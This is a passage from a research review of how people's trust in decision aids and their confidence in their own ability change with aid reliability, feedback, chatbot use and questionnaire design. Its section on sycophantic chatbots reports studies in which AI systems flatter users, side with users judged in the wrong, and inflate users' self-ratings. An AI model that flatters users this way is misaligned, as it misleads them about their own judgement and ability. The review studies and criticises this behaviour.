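### When the aid gets better or worse

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trust follows experience, which would mean it rises when an aid improves. In the study, 98 people, mostly students, judged whether a picture made of coloured squares contained more blue or more orange. The split was always 51 to 49, and the picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. An aid gave its recommendation beforehand. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants knew that accuracy might vary, but nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right.

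Both groups received 225 right recommendations and 75 wrong ones, but in a different order. The Beta model, with equal weights and a starting trust of 0.80, predicts how trust will change in people who can see whether each recommendation was right. In the group whose aid got worse, trust should be 0.97 after the first block and then fall to 0.75. In the group whose aid improved, it should be 0.55 after the first block and then rise to 0.75.

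Trust fell in both groups. It started high and declined when the aid got worse, as expected, but it also declined steadily when the aid went from useless to perfect. The agreement formula suggests why people might have missed the improvement. If they were right 60% of the time on their own, they would have agreed with the aid on about 25 trials in the first block and 30 in the last, a difference few people would notice. Rittenberg and colleagues also found that the aid's accuracy affected trust more among people with higher self-confidence, which fits the formula if the confident people were in fact better at the task.

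In a second experiment, 49 new participants used an aid that started at 70% accuracy, improved to 100% by the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain after a bad start, and that people should begin using an aid only once it is reliable enough. The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is weak. The 70% group was recruited separately, and in the first block it trusted its aid less than the earlier group had trusted an aid that performed at chance. The two groups may have used the trust scale differently.

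The same laboratory then changed the procedure twice. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people give their own answer before they saw the advice, again without feedback. Trust did not change detectably across the six blocks, and the two groups did not differ. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, showed 80 people the correct answer after each of 300 trials. Trust stayed flat again, but the group that had started with the accurate aid trusted the aid more throughout.

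| | Correct answer shown | Aid falls from 100% to 50% | Aid rises from 50% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model, equal weights | Yes | Trust falls from 0.97 to 0.75 | Trust rises from 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Trust fell | Trust fell |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Flat | Flat, at a similar level |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Flat | Flat, at a lower level |

The result with feedback is the hardest to explain. Participants saw the aid fail about 25 times in the 50 trials of a 50% block and never fail in another block a few minutes earlier or later, yet on average their trust ratings did not change. Holland and Neyedli suggest that people form an early opinion and then stop watching closely. If so, early evidence affects trust more than late evidence, and trust does not follow a simple running tally of the aid's successes and failures.

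Inattention could also explain the two flat results. Both come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and someone who is clicking through will leave a slider where it was. Holland and colleagues discarded 59 of 139 participants because those participants' first answers were close to guesswork. Holland and Neyedli report no such check.

The lasting gap between Holland and Neyedli's groups also calls for some caution. Participants first rated their trust after ten trials, so the groups might have differed before they used the aid. The test of the difference has 452 degrees of freedom, but a comparison of 80 people would normally have 78. This suggests that the analysis counted each person's six blocks as if they came from different people, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. Holland and colleagues found no trace of a first impression in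 a closely related experiment without feedback, so I would not call the effect established.

People can tell a good aid from a bad one when the task is easy enough to check. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, 24 people watched a model's answers in a task with letters on a screen, and they clearly trusted the model more when it was right 90% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. If the observer hardly ever errs, which is not the case in the colour task, h is close to 1 and agreement is close to the aid's true accuracy.

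### Drivers, robots and pilots

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and the participants could lose only a small bonus. There is less evidence from other settings, and some of it is contradictory.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, gave 48 drivers a 21-question trust scale before and after half an hour of automated driving in a simulator. They split the drivers at the average score into a high-trust and a low-trust group. The gap between the groups seems to have narrowed by the end (p = 0.023). The drive may have raised trust in the low group and lowered it in the high group, but some narrowing would be likely even if nobody had changed their mind, because people with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average when they answer the same questions again. Zhang and colleagues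 report no test of whether trust rose or fell overall.

Two recent experiments with robots measured trust at four points: before use, after a block without errors, after an error, and after a further block. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, from 2026, people who saw the robot's cues trusted it more after the error-free block, less after a misleading cue, and more again once the cues were right. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, from 2025, trust instead fell after the error-free block and rose after the error. If trust depended only on the robot's successes and failures, it could not have fallen after a run of successes. Participants in the 2025 experiment may have been rating something other than errors, such as how dull or slow the robot was to work with, but the ratings can't show whether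 they were.

Studies of longer use mostly ask participants to imagine it. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined going on a 28-day jungle trip while a robot at home fed their pet. Average trust started at 5.0 out of 10 and rose to 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8 after the first, second and third weeks. The robot then malfunctioned, and trust fell to 3.4, well below its starting level. Most of the gain came in the first week, as the Beta model would predict, but such a large fall after three good weeks means that people gave the malfunction far more weight than any one success. A hungry pet is also worse than a wrong answer about a picture, so the weight people give a failure probably depends on how serious its consequences are.

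In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators who had logged about 2,200 flight hours on average. Each flew four five-minute simulated trials, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable, and filled in a trust checklist after each trial. Aviators who had scored higher on an earlier questionnaire about their general trust in technology also gave the automation higher trust ratings (p = 0.047). Ranes and colleagues don't report whether ratings were higher after the more reliable trials, so it is unclear whether the pilots learned anything about the automation from twenty minutes of use.

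## How using an aid changes confidence in one's own ability

A passport officer who has used face-matching software for a month has little evidence of how well she matches faces alone, because the software contributed to almost every decision she made. To estimate her own ability, she has to discount that contribution, and she may discount too little and overrate herself. If the software shows a confidence figure beside each answer, her own confidence may drift towards that figure. She may also treat every success or failure as her own. Or she may discover that she is better at matching faces than she thought, in which case a higher self-rating corrects an earlier underestimate.

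All four can raise the same confidence rating on a questionnaire. To tell whether a rise is accurate, a researcher has to both ask people about their unaided ability and measure it, and many of the experiments below did only one.

### Taking credit for the aid's work

In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) ran eight experiments with 2,440 people to find out when people fail to notice how much they depend on outside help. The tasks covered general knowledge, memory for particular experiences, and problem solving. In all three, people judged their own ability more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose it.

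A delay probably works because it gives people time to get stuck. Someone who looks at a crossword clue for half a minute before seeing the solution knows that she hadn't found it, but if she sees the clue and solution together, she may feel that she would have. Having to ask for help has a similar effect, because people usually notice that they need it before they ask. At the passport desk, SAME appears with the faces, without the officer requesting it. If this explanation is right, these are the conditions in which she is most likely to overestimate her own ability.

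Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that searching for explanations online raised people's estimates of their own knowledge. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) describes this as misattribution, meaning that people count what they have looked up as something they knew. It also cites Stone and Storm's finding that people use the speed of a search to judge how well they will recall the information later, although that speed reflects the search engine rather than their memory.

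People can also overrate themselves without taking credit for anything. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) found in six experiments with 2,225 people that repeatedly watching others perform a skill can make people think they have acquired it. An officer who watches software match faces all day might start to think that matching faces is easy, even if she never uses the software's answers.

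*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with a chatbot. In it, 246 people worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. Before and after the session, they estimated how many problems they would solve with ChatGPT and without it, and how many ChatGPT would solve alone.

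| Problems solved, out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (other people) |

The last figure comes from 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without help in an earlier study. Fernandes and colleagues did not measure what their own participants could do alone.

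Participants overestimated their score with ChatGPT by 3.5 problems, but their estimates of what they could do without it didn't change on average. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, treats the overestimate as central evidence that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce with AI. If participants had credited themselves with ChatGPT's work, however, their estimates of what they could do without it should have risen.

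A simpler explanation is that participants overrated ChatGPT. They thought it would solve about four more problems than it did. Someone who copies answers from a program she believes gets 17 or 18 right will expect a similar score, even if she doesn't overrate her own ability. Participants expected to score slightly lower with ChatGPT than they thought it would score alone. They also thought it had added 4.9 problems to their score, while comparison with the earlier study suggests about 3.5, so if anything they gave it too much credit.

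The estimates for ChatGPT contain some errors. Answers between 0 and 20 that average 17.74 can't have a standard deviation as large as the published 8.65, so somebody must have entered a number above 20. The two groups whose answers show no sign of such an entry averaged 17.7 and 18.0, so the typical estimate was still far too high.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how sure they were of each answer (trial confidence). Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, although only 65% of all answers were right. Participants were thus overconfident in answers they had reached with ChatGPT's help, which may again reflect too much faith in ChatGPT.

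A second study with 452 people replicated these findings, according to the published article's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that half of the participants worked without AI and that accurate self-assessment earned extra pay. This must describe the second study, because everyone in the first used ChatGPT. The extra pay makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the overestimation. The news coverage also emphasized that people who knew more about AI overestimated themselves more. In the first study, the correlation was 0.21, so technical knowledge of AI accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people.

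A more direct test, in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), compared 704 people's predicted and actual scores on a final test of six questions. Those who had not used AI scored 0.93 questions higher than they predicted, and those who had used it without any further support scored 0.53 higher. Both groups underrated themselves, so AI use did not make people overconfident here. The differences among the experiment's five groups were not statistically significant. The smaller error in the AI group could reflect higher predictions or lower scores.

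### Taking over the aid's stated confidence

Many aids show a confidence percentage with each answer, such as "SAME, 80%". In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI displays. Their 270 participants read short profiles of Americans, with details such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 judgements in each of three stages, and only the second stage included the AI. It was right on 32 of its 40 cases and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%.

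In every stage, participants first gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 51% to 100%. In the middle stage, they did this before seeing the AI's answer to the same question. Li and colleagues therefore measured trial confidence in unaided answers, which is closer to self-confidence than most measures in this field. For each stage, they averaged each participant's confidence and calculated how far it was from 80.4%.

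The distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations from the first stage to the second. In the third stage, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The shift was weaker among the half of participants who were told after every question whether they had been right. By the third stage it was no longer statistically significant in this group (p = 0.09), while participants without feedback kept most of it. It made no detectable difference whether participants received the AI's answer as advice, had an automatic rule choose whichever answer had the higher confidence, or just watched the AI decide.

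This shift usually made people's confidence less accurate. They were right about 64% of the time throughout, so any increase in confidence did not reflect better performance. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its 80% took their confidence further from their actual accuracy. Only 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its figure made their confidence more accurate.

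The experiment doesn't establish that the displayed confidence figure caused the shift. Every participant worked with the same AI, and nobody completed all three stages without one. Koch describes the participants as having worked with a "high-confidence AI", but the experiment had no low-confidence AI for comparison. Most people began below 80%, so anything that made them more confident, including practice, would also have brought them closer to the AI. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but note that some people who began above 80% became less confident. That could have happened without the AI's influence, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people repeat them. A better test would give two groups the same AI answers with different confidence figures attached.

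The evidence that people pick up confidence from each other is stronger. Logg and her co-authors put people into pairs at random and found that partners came to overrate their own performance to a similar degree. In a controlled experiment, seeing overconfident peers made people more overconfident. The effect was still present days later and carried over to other kinds of task, and people did not report being aware of it. These studies measured how people ranked themselves, which reflects belief about ability more closely than the certainty that Li and colleagues recorded. It is still unknown whether seeing an aid's confidence percentage has as lasting an effect as seeing a confident colleague.

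A person's certainty about the final answer changes more easily. When the AI acted as an advisor, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. Their confidence differed from the AI's by an average of 7.9 percentage points for first answers and 3.0 points for final answers. This may be reasonable, since a matching answer from an 80%-accurate program is good evidence that you are right.

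Greater confidence is less reasonable when the advice is wrong. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* describes five experiments in which Capraro and co-researchers gave 3,132 people questions on which the AI's advice was incorrect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, and that the share of people willing to say they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people for accuracy raised the figures with AI only to 16% and 8%. Confidence in the answers more than doubled when it should have fallen. But the experiments measured confidence in individual answers, and someone who is sure of a wrong answer because a chatbot supplied it may not think any better of her own ability.

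### Treating the pair's results as one's own

Feedback helped the participants in Li and colleagues' experiment because it showed them whether their own first answers were right. Workers more often get feedback on the final decision, to which both they and the aid contributed. Suppose our officer is right 82% of the time alone and 91% with the software, as the average participant was in the 2024 face-matching experiment. If she learned the outcome of every case and took 91% as her accuracy without the software, she would overestimate her own ability by nine percentage points.

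An aid's mistakes can lower its user's self-confidence. In 2022, Chong and colleagues studied people who could accept or reject chess moves suggested by an AI. As Li and colleagues summarise the results, people's confidence in themselves rose after good feedback and fell after bad feedback. When the AI's suggestions got worse, the person and the AI together made more mistakes, the feedback got worse, and people became less confident in themselves, even though the AI's decline was not evidence of how well they played.

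In an example from *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with two versions of a chatbot, one much more inclined to agree with whatever they said. One participant thought they had done worse with the more agreeable version because their own questions had been irrelevant or uninformed. Another thought that version had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. In both cases, the chatbot's design was at least partly responsible.

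Colombatto and colleagues studied people who got no feedback. In their first experiment, 200 people wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. They could press a button for advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand, and did so for 81% of the events. Before each plan, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning that event, and afterwards how confident they had been. Each rating concerns a single event, and the second is ambiguous because people who have just pasted in the advice may or may not count it as part of their planning.

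People who declined the advice ended up more confident in themselves than people who took it, by about 0.19 standard deviations among those with average confidence beforehand. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that finishing a plan alone may have shown people that they could do it, or that people may have wanted to justify refusing help.

It is hard to say whether the increase was accurate. People who declined the advice wrote plans that covered 27% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 55% for people who took it. But ChatGPT scored the plans, and much of the advantage came from copying detailed advice. The researchers had also deleted one important step from the advice, and 30% of the plans by people who declined it included that step, compared with 15% of the plans by people who took it.

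In the second experiment, 300 people could not choose whether to get advice. About half received it on the second and third events, and the rest planned every event alone. Among people who planned alone, those who began one standard deviation above average confidence finished 0.79 above it, and those who began one below finished 0.79 below. Among people with advice, both figures were 0.68. Unconfident people therefore finished slightly higher with advice than they would have otherwise, and confident people slightly lower. Advice made no difference for people who began with average confidence (p = 0.999). Colombatto and colleagues interpret the weaker link between starting and final confidence as a larger boost, and conclude that advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but the analysis supports that conclusion only for people who began with below-average confidence.

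The narrowing is also uncertain (p = 0.042), and the researchers had expanded the sample from 200 to 300, as planned if the first results were inconclusive. The evidence that advice raised people's confidence in the AI is clearer. Among those who received advice, people who copied more of it reported more confidence in themselves afterwards, but they chose how much to copy, so copying may not explain the difference.

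The experiment also tested whether any change lasted. Everyone planned the first and fourth events alone. People's self-confidence fell very slightly from the first to the fourth, by the same amount whether or not they had received advice in between. Two rounds of advice may be too few to have a lasting effect, and planning a dinner party may tell people little about planning a recruitment day. Li and colleagues' participants made the same kind of judgement 120 times, and their confidence stayed changed for 40 decisions after the AI was removed. A border officer's work is more like the income task than the event planning, so a change in her self-confidence may be more likely to last.

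### Learning one's own accuracy from agreement

People who become more confident in their own ability after using an aid may be right to, because they may have improved, as when a student learns about a topic with a chatbot's help. But using an aid can also leave people worse at the task. Koch describes a field experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics. Students who used the basic version did 48% better than the control group in practice sessions but 17% worse in later tests without the tutor. A student whose self-confidence stayed the same after using the basic version might therefore have become overconfident.

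A person can also learn how good she already was. If an officer knows how accurate her software is, the rate at which they agree tells her about herself instead of about the software. With a for the software's accuracy and errors that are unrelated to hers,

own accuracy = (agreement − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1).

Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, as the manufacturer has told her, and she agrees with it on 79% of travellers. Her own accuracy is then (0.79 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 82%. If she had thought she was right only 64% of the time, she would have expected to agree with the software on 63% of travellers. Agreeing more often than she expected is good evidence that she had underrated herself, even if she never finds out who was right in any particular case.

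She needs enough cases to make a precise estimate. After 40 pairs of faces, chance would leave her estimate uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. After 1,000 travellers, the uncertainty would be about 3 points. A weaker aid makes the estimate less precise because dividing by 2a − 1 magnifies chance fluctuations. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, the uncertainty after 40 cases is about 24 points. If the aid answers at random, she can't learn anything about her own ability from how often they agree.

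She also has to be right about the software's accuracy. If she believes it is only 88% accurate, the same 79% agreement implies that she is 88% accurate too, so underrating the software would lead her to overrate herself. The agreement rate alone cannot determine both accuracies. If she is unsure about both, seeing more agreement than she expected is a reason to raise both estimates.

In the 2024 face-matching experiment, unexpectedly high agreement with the aid may therefore have raised participants' self-confidence as well as their trust, which would explain why both ratings rose while the gap between them barely changed. Participants' estimates of their own unaided accuracy rose about a quarter of the way to their actual accuracy. But the explanation is only a conjecture, because participants may not have formed their own answers to compare with the aid's.

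### Errors that the person and the aid share

The calculation also assumes that the officer's errors are unrelated to the software's. When both make the same mistake, their agreement looks to her like confirmation that she was right. The table shows what an officer who is right 82% of the time would conclude if she used software that is right 95% of the time and applied the formula without knowing how their errors were related.

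| What produces the agreement | Agreement | Accuracy she would infer |
|---|---|---|
| She is right whenever the software is wrong | 77% | 80% |
| Her errors are unrelated to the software's | 79% | 82% |
| She is wrong whenever the software is wrong | 87% | 91% |
| She sees the advice first and usually accepts it | 91% | 95% |

She overrates herself by nine points if she is also wrong whenever the software is, but underrates herself by only two if their mistakes never coincide. The possible overestimate is larger because two accurate judges with unrelated errors would seldom be wrong together, so the number of shared errors can fall only slightly below that level but can rise well above it.

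The last row uses the results of the 2024 experiment, in which participants' final answers matched the aid's on about 36 of 40 pairs. A participant who treated her final answers as independent of the aid's would have concluded that she was 95% accurate alone. But she would have been measuring how often she followed the aid's advice, and taking credit for its work. Participants can avoid this mistake only by forming an answer before they see the aid's.

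Even answering first fails as a protection if people share the AI's errors, as the experiment with income profiles shows. Participants there were right 64% of the time, and the AI 80%. If their errors had been unrelated, participants' first answers would have agreed with the AI on 58% of cases, but when the AI was an advisor they agreed on at least 69%. That much agreement implies that participants were also wrong on about five of the eight cases the AI got wrong, compared with the three expected by chance. This figure is rough, because the 64% is an average over all the stages and groups. But we should expect some shared errors, because a married executive with a degree who earns little will mislead both people and statistical models.

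By the formula, people who agree with an 80%-accurate AI 69% of the time should be 82% accurate themselves, but the participants' true accuracy was 18 points lower. Their confidence could have moved towards 80% because the AI kept agreeing with them, even if they ignored its confidence figures. This would also explain why feedback weakened the shift, since feedback reveals the cases where both the participant and the AI were wrong. Giving two groups the same AI answers with different confidence figures would separate the two explanations. The groups' confidence in themselves should differ if people adopt the displayed figures, but not if they learn from agreement.

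### Chatbots that agree too readily

A sycophantic chatbot endorses whatever the user says, so its agreement contains no information about either of them. A user who treats the agreement as an independent opinion has reason to think better of the chatbot and of herself, so we might expect her ratings of both to rise together. Several recent experiments measured these ratings.

Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot that took their side or with one that did not. People rated the flattering chatbot's responses about 9% higher in quality and had more trust in its ability and integrity. In the published version of the paper, a single conversation with it also left people more convinced they had been right. About 2,400 people took part, according to Fortune (2026), and 13% more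 of them were inclined to return to the flattering chatbot.

So trust and a favourable view of oneself rose together. But believing one was in the right in a quarrel is a moral judgement about one episode, not confidence in one's ability to do a task. It also can't be checked against a correct answer. The closest substitute is other people's opinion, and the published version reports that AI systems took the user's side in 51% of online posts where the human consensus was that the user was in the wrong. By that standard, much of the extra conviction would be unjustified.

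Rathje and colleagues came closer to measuring beliefs about ability. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this overplacement, which they distinguish from overestimating one's own score. The experiments did not test intelligence, but a short chat about a topic such as politics is very unlikely to have improved it, so the average rise in self-ratings was almost certainly unwarranted. People also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They apparently took agreement as a sign of the chatbot's quality, even though agreement from a sycophantic chatbot is not evidence of quality.

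Other experiments find that trust in the aid and confidence in oneself can change separately. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two flattering ones. People trusted the objective version about half a point less than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. Across all versions, people's confidence rose by 0.38 points on average over a discussion, and this average did not differ detectably between versions. However, the odds that a person's confidence fell were about five times as high with the objective version as with the ordinary one.

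People in that experiment also trusted the ordinary chatbot about as much as the flattering ones, perhaps because it was already flattering enough. Cheng and colleagues found that eleven ordinary AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If ordinary chatbots are already that flattering, experiments that add flattery to one will underestimate how much flattery affects trust and self-rating, because the comparison group also receives a good deal of flattery.

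Contrary to the expected pattern, novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* thought they had improved more at the task with the less flattering chatbot (p = 0.04), and they rated both versions similarly for helpfulness and reliability. The difference in perceived improvement may be due to chance, since it was one of several comparisons, but the task may matter as well. People fixing a faulty program can see whether it works in the end, and a chatbot that merely agrees won't fix it, whereas people asking whether they treated a sister fairly get no such test. Even so, one participant rated the less flattering chatbot as unreliable after it correctly told them that their model was overfitting (learning its training data too closely), because they still believed their own theory.

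Making people warier of the chatbot may not undo the confidence in themselves that they gained from using it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured the same people's trust in the chatbot and their belief that they were in the right. As its title indicates, labels that warned of flattery changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Similarly, a passport officer who reads that her software makes more errors than she had thought might trust it less at once, but keep the good opinion of her own eye for faces that she formed while its answers matched hers.

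## What ratings before and after a task can and cannot show

Researchers usually ask people to rate their trust or self-confidence before and after using an aid to see whether it has changed. If a passport officer's trust rating goes from 6 to 7, she may trust the software more, but she may also have read the question differently the second time or hesitated between 6 and 7 both times. Even if her trust did rise, something other than the software may have caused it.

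### The questionnaires

The shortest questionnaire in common use is Lee and Moray's (1994) pair of ratings, one for trust in the automation and one for confidence in doing the job oneself. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) quotes the trust question as "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" Someone who hasn't used the controller yet can't answer that, so researchers who want a rating before use have to change the tense. They are then comparing a forecast with a rating based partly on memory.

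The most widely used questionnaire with a published source is a checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury from 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" as examples. Researchers often reverse the scores for the negative statements and average all 12 into one trust score. But one statement is "I am familiar with the system", which almost anyone will agree with more strongly after using the system. If an officer's answer to that statement rises from 2 to 5 and her other answers stay the same, her trust score rises by a quarter of a point.

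Newer questionnaires have similar problems. Körber's 2018 scale has 19 statements, and the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists "The system works reliably" and "The developers are trustworthy" among them. These make sense both before and after use, but "The system state was always clear to me" only makes sense afterwards, and "I already know similar systems" may become true just from using the aid. Researchers can score Körber's five groups of statements separately, so when comparing ratings before and after use, they could keep only the groups that suit both occasions.

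Schaefer designed her 40-item scale for use before and after an interaction. As Kohn and colleagues describe it, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet some criterion. A percentage means the same thing on both occasions, unlike a 6 on a trust scale. However, some items suit robots better than software, and 40 are too many to answer in the middle of a task.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a four-part scale of trust in generative AI, covering competence, benevolence and integrity, emotional trust, and perceived risk. Two people could have the same total even if one mainly thinks a chatbot is accurate and the other mainly feels attached to it. Only the belief that it is accurate is close to what this report means by trust in a decision aid.

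### What validation has tested

*Trust in automated vehicles* lists internal consistency and stability as separate parts of a questionnaire's reliability. Internal consistency means that people who agree with one statement about trust tend to agree with the others. Stability means that people whose trust hasn't changed give the same answers when they fill in the questionnaire again. Comparisons of ratings before and after use depend on stability, but researchers have mostly checked internal consistency.

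In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) identified 62 trust questionnaires from a sample of 173 experimental papers. They found no reported check of any kind for 24% of the questionnaires, and only Cronbach's alpha for another 24%. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, but it also goes up when a questionnaire gets longer or its statements get more alike. About a third of the experiments used a questionnaire that the researchers had developed themselves. Razin and Feigh's highest grade required a proper check of internal consistency and an analysis of which statements go together, but it didn't require that anyone had answered the questionnaire twice.

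The Jian checklist was developed using unusual methods. Expert reviewers in the HRI Scale Database point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words during development but published a scale made of statements. They didn't report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found evidence that the checklist skews answers towards positive ratings, and found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. This bias matters more when measuring how much people trust a system than when measuring whether their trust has changed. If the wording adds half a point to everyone's score both before and after the task, subtracting one score from the other removes the extra half point. But scores that start nearer the top of the scale have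 less room to rise.

Researchers also dispute whether the checklist measures one thing. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then fill in the checklist. A model with a single trust dimension fitted the answers poorly. A model that treated the seven positive statements as measuring trust and the five negative ones as measuring distrust fitted acceptably. If this is right, a single average can mislead. Suppose that after a month our officer no longer suspects the software of being deceptive, but still expects it to be right as often as before. Her combined score would rise because her distrust had fallen, even though her trust hadn't changed.

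I'm not sure the split between positive and negative statements is as deep as Scharowski and colleagues believe. Razin and Feigh warn that the two can form separate groups simply because people respond differently to negative wording. Researchers comparing ratings before and after a task can easily report both scores and check whether they move together. Comparing changes across different questionnaires is riskier. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that the trust scales they examined measured two different things.

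Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers modify the original questionnaire items in more than half of publications on trust in AI, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) cautions that such changes can easily undermine a validated scale. Changing the wording between the first and second rating is worse, because then even one person's two ratings aren't comparable.

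The most favourable evidence for the checklist comes from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In each of its first two studies, 270 people read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, and then completed the checklist. Those who read about a system that performed well gave trust ratings 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher than those who read about one that performed badly. The checklist can therefore detect large differences between systems that people have read about. The rises in the 2024 face-matching experiment were changes within the same people and were about 0.18 standard deviations, roughly a ninth of the smaller difference. The checklist could still be much too insensitive to detect changes of that kind.

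The most important test for before-and-after research is measurement invariance, which checks whether people with the same underlying trust give the same answers regardless of group or occasion. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* reports such tests across genders and nationalities. The scale passed for gender. Across nationalities, the statements related to trust in the same way, but people with equal trust gave different average answers to some of them. If using an aid shifted answers to some statements in this way, the average score would change even though nobody's trust had changed. No test from 2025 or 2026 comparing a trust scale before and after use was found.

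### Other reasons for a rise

A higher rating after the task doesn't show that the aid caused the increase, even if the questionnaire is perfect. Several other explanations are possible, and some fit the 2024 experiment better than others.

Practice is the most obvious other possible explanation for the rise in self-confidence in the 2024 study. After 80 pairs of faces, people may feel that they have become better at the task. The unaided groups in Carragher and Hancock's earlier experiments barely improved with practice, but people can feel more capable without being more accurate. Practice explains less well why people also trusted the aid more.

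A hard first block could have a similar effect. If people find it harder than they expected, their self-confidence drops, and the "before" rating records a low point. In the 2024 experiment, participants' estimates of their own accuracy fell over the unaided half and later recovered about 63% of the loss. We can see the fall only because Carragher and colleagues had asked for that estimate before the first block. They didn't ask about trust in the aid that early, so there is no similar evidence that trust was recovering from a low point.

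Before the task, the yes-or-no question was whether people trusted the aid to help, but afterward it was whether the aid had helped. Nothing in the paper suggests that the two 0-to-10 questions also changed.

People can also change their standard for what a number means, which psychologists call response shift. An officer might rate her face-matching ability 6 because she seldom forgets a face. After a day of comparing strangers' photographs, she might realise how hard the task is for everyone and rate the same ability 7. Response shift could have contributed to the rise in the self-confidence rating in the 2024 experiment. It is less likely to explain the rise in estimated accuracy, because 69% of pairs correct means the same thing to everyone.

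Some participants may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find. Carragher and colleagues told people that the study was about humans using state-of-the-art facial recognition systems, then asked them the same questions about the system twice in about 15 minutes. A cooperative participant might have concluded that her opinion of the system should improve. But such a guess would not easily explain why participants also rated themselves higher after the task, or why fewer of them then thought the aid was more accurate than they were.

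Ceiling effects can hide a rise in trust but can't create one. Someone who rates her trust in the aid 10 out of 10 before the task can't rate it higher afterward, even if her trust has grown. In the 2024 study, trust started higher than self-confidence, so it had less room to rise. I'm therefore less sure that trust relative to self-confidence stayed the same, because trust might have risen more than self-confidence on a scale with more room at the top.

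The last explanation is regression to the mean. When people give an unusually low rating the first time, chance is usually part of the reason, and their next rating tends to be more ordinary. If ratings vary equally on both occasions, the average stays the same, and the correlation between them is r, then

expected distance from the average the second time = r × distance the first time.

If ratings before and after the task have a correlation of 0.7, a group that starts 2 points below average should finish 1.4 points below it, a rise of 0.6 without any real change. A group that starts 2 points above average should fall by 0.6 for the same reason. Across a whole sample these rises and falls cancel out, so regression to the mean can't explain why the average rating of all 160 people rose in 2024.

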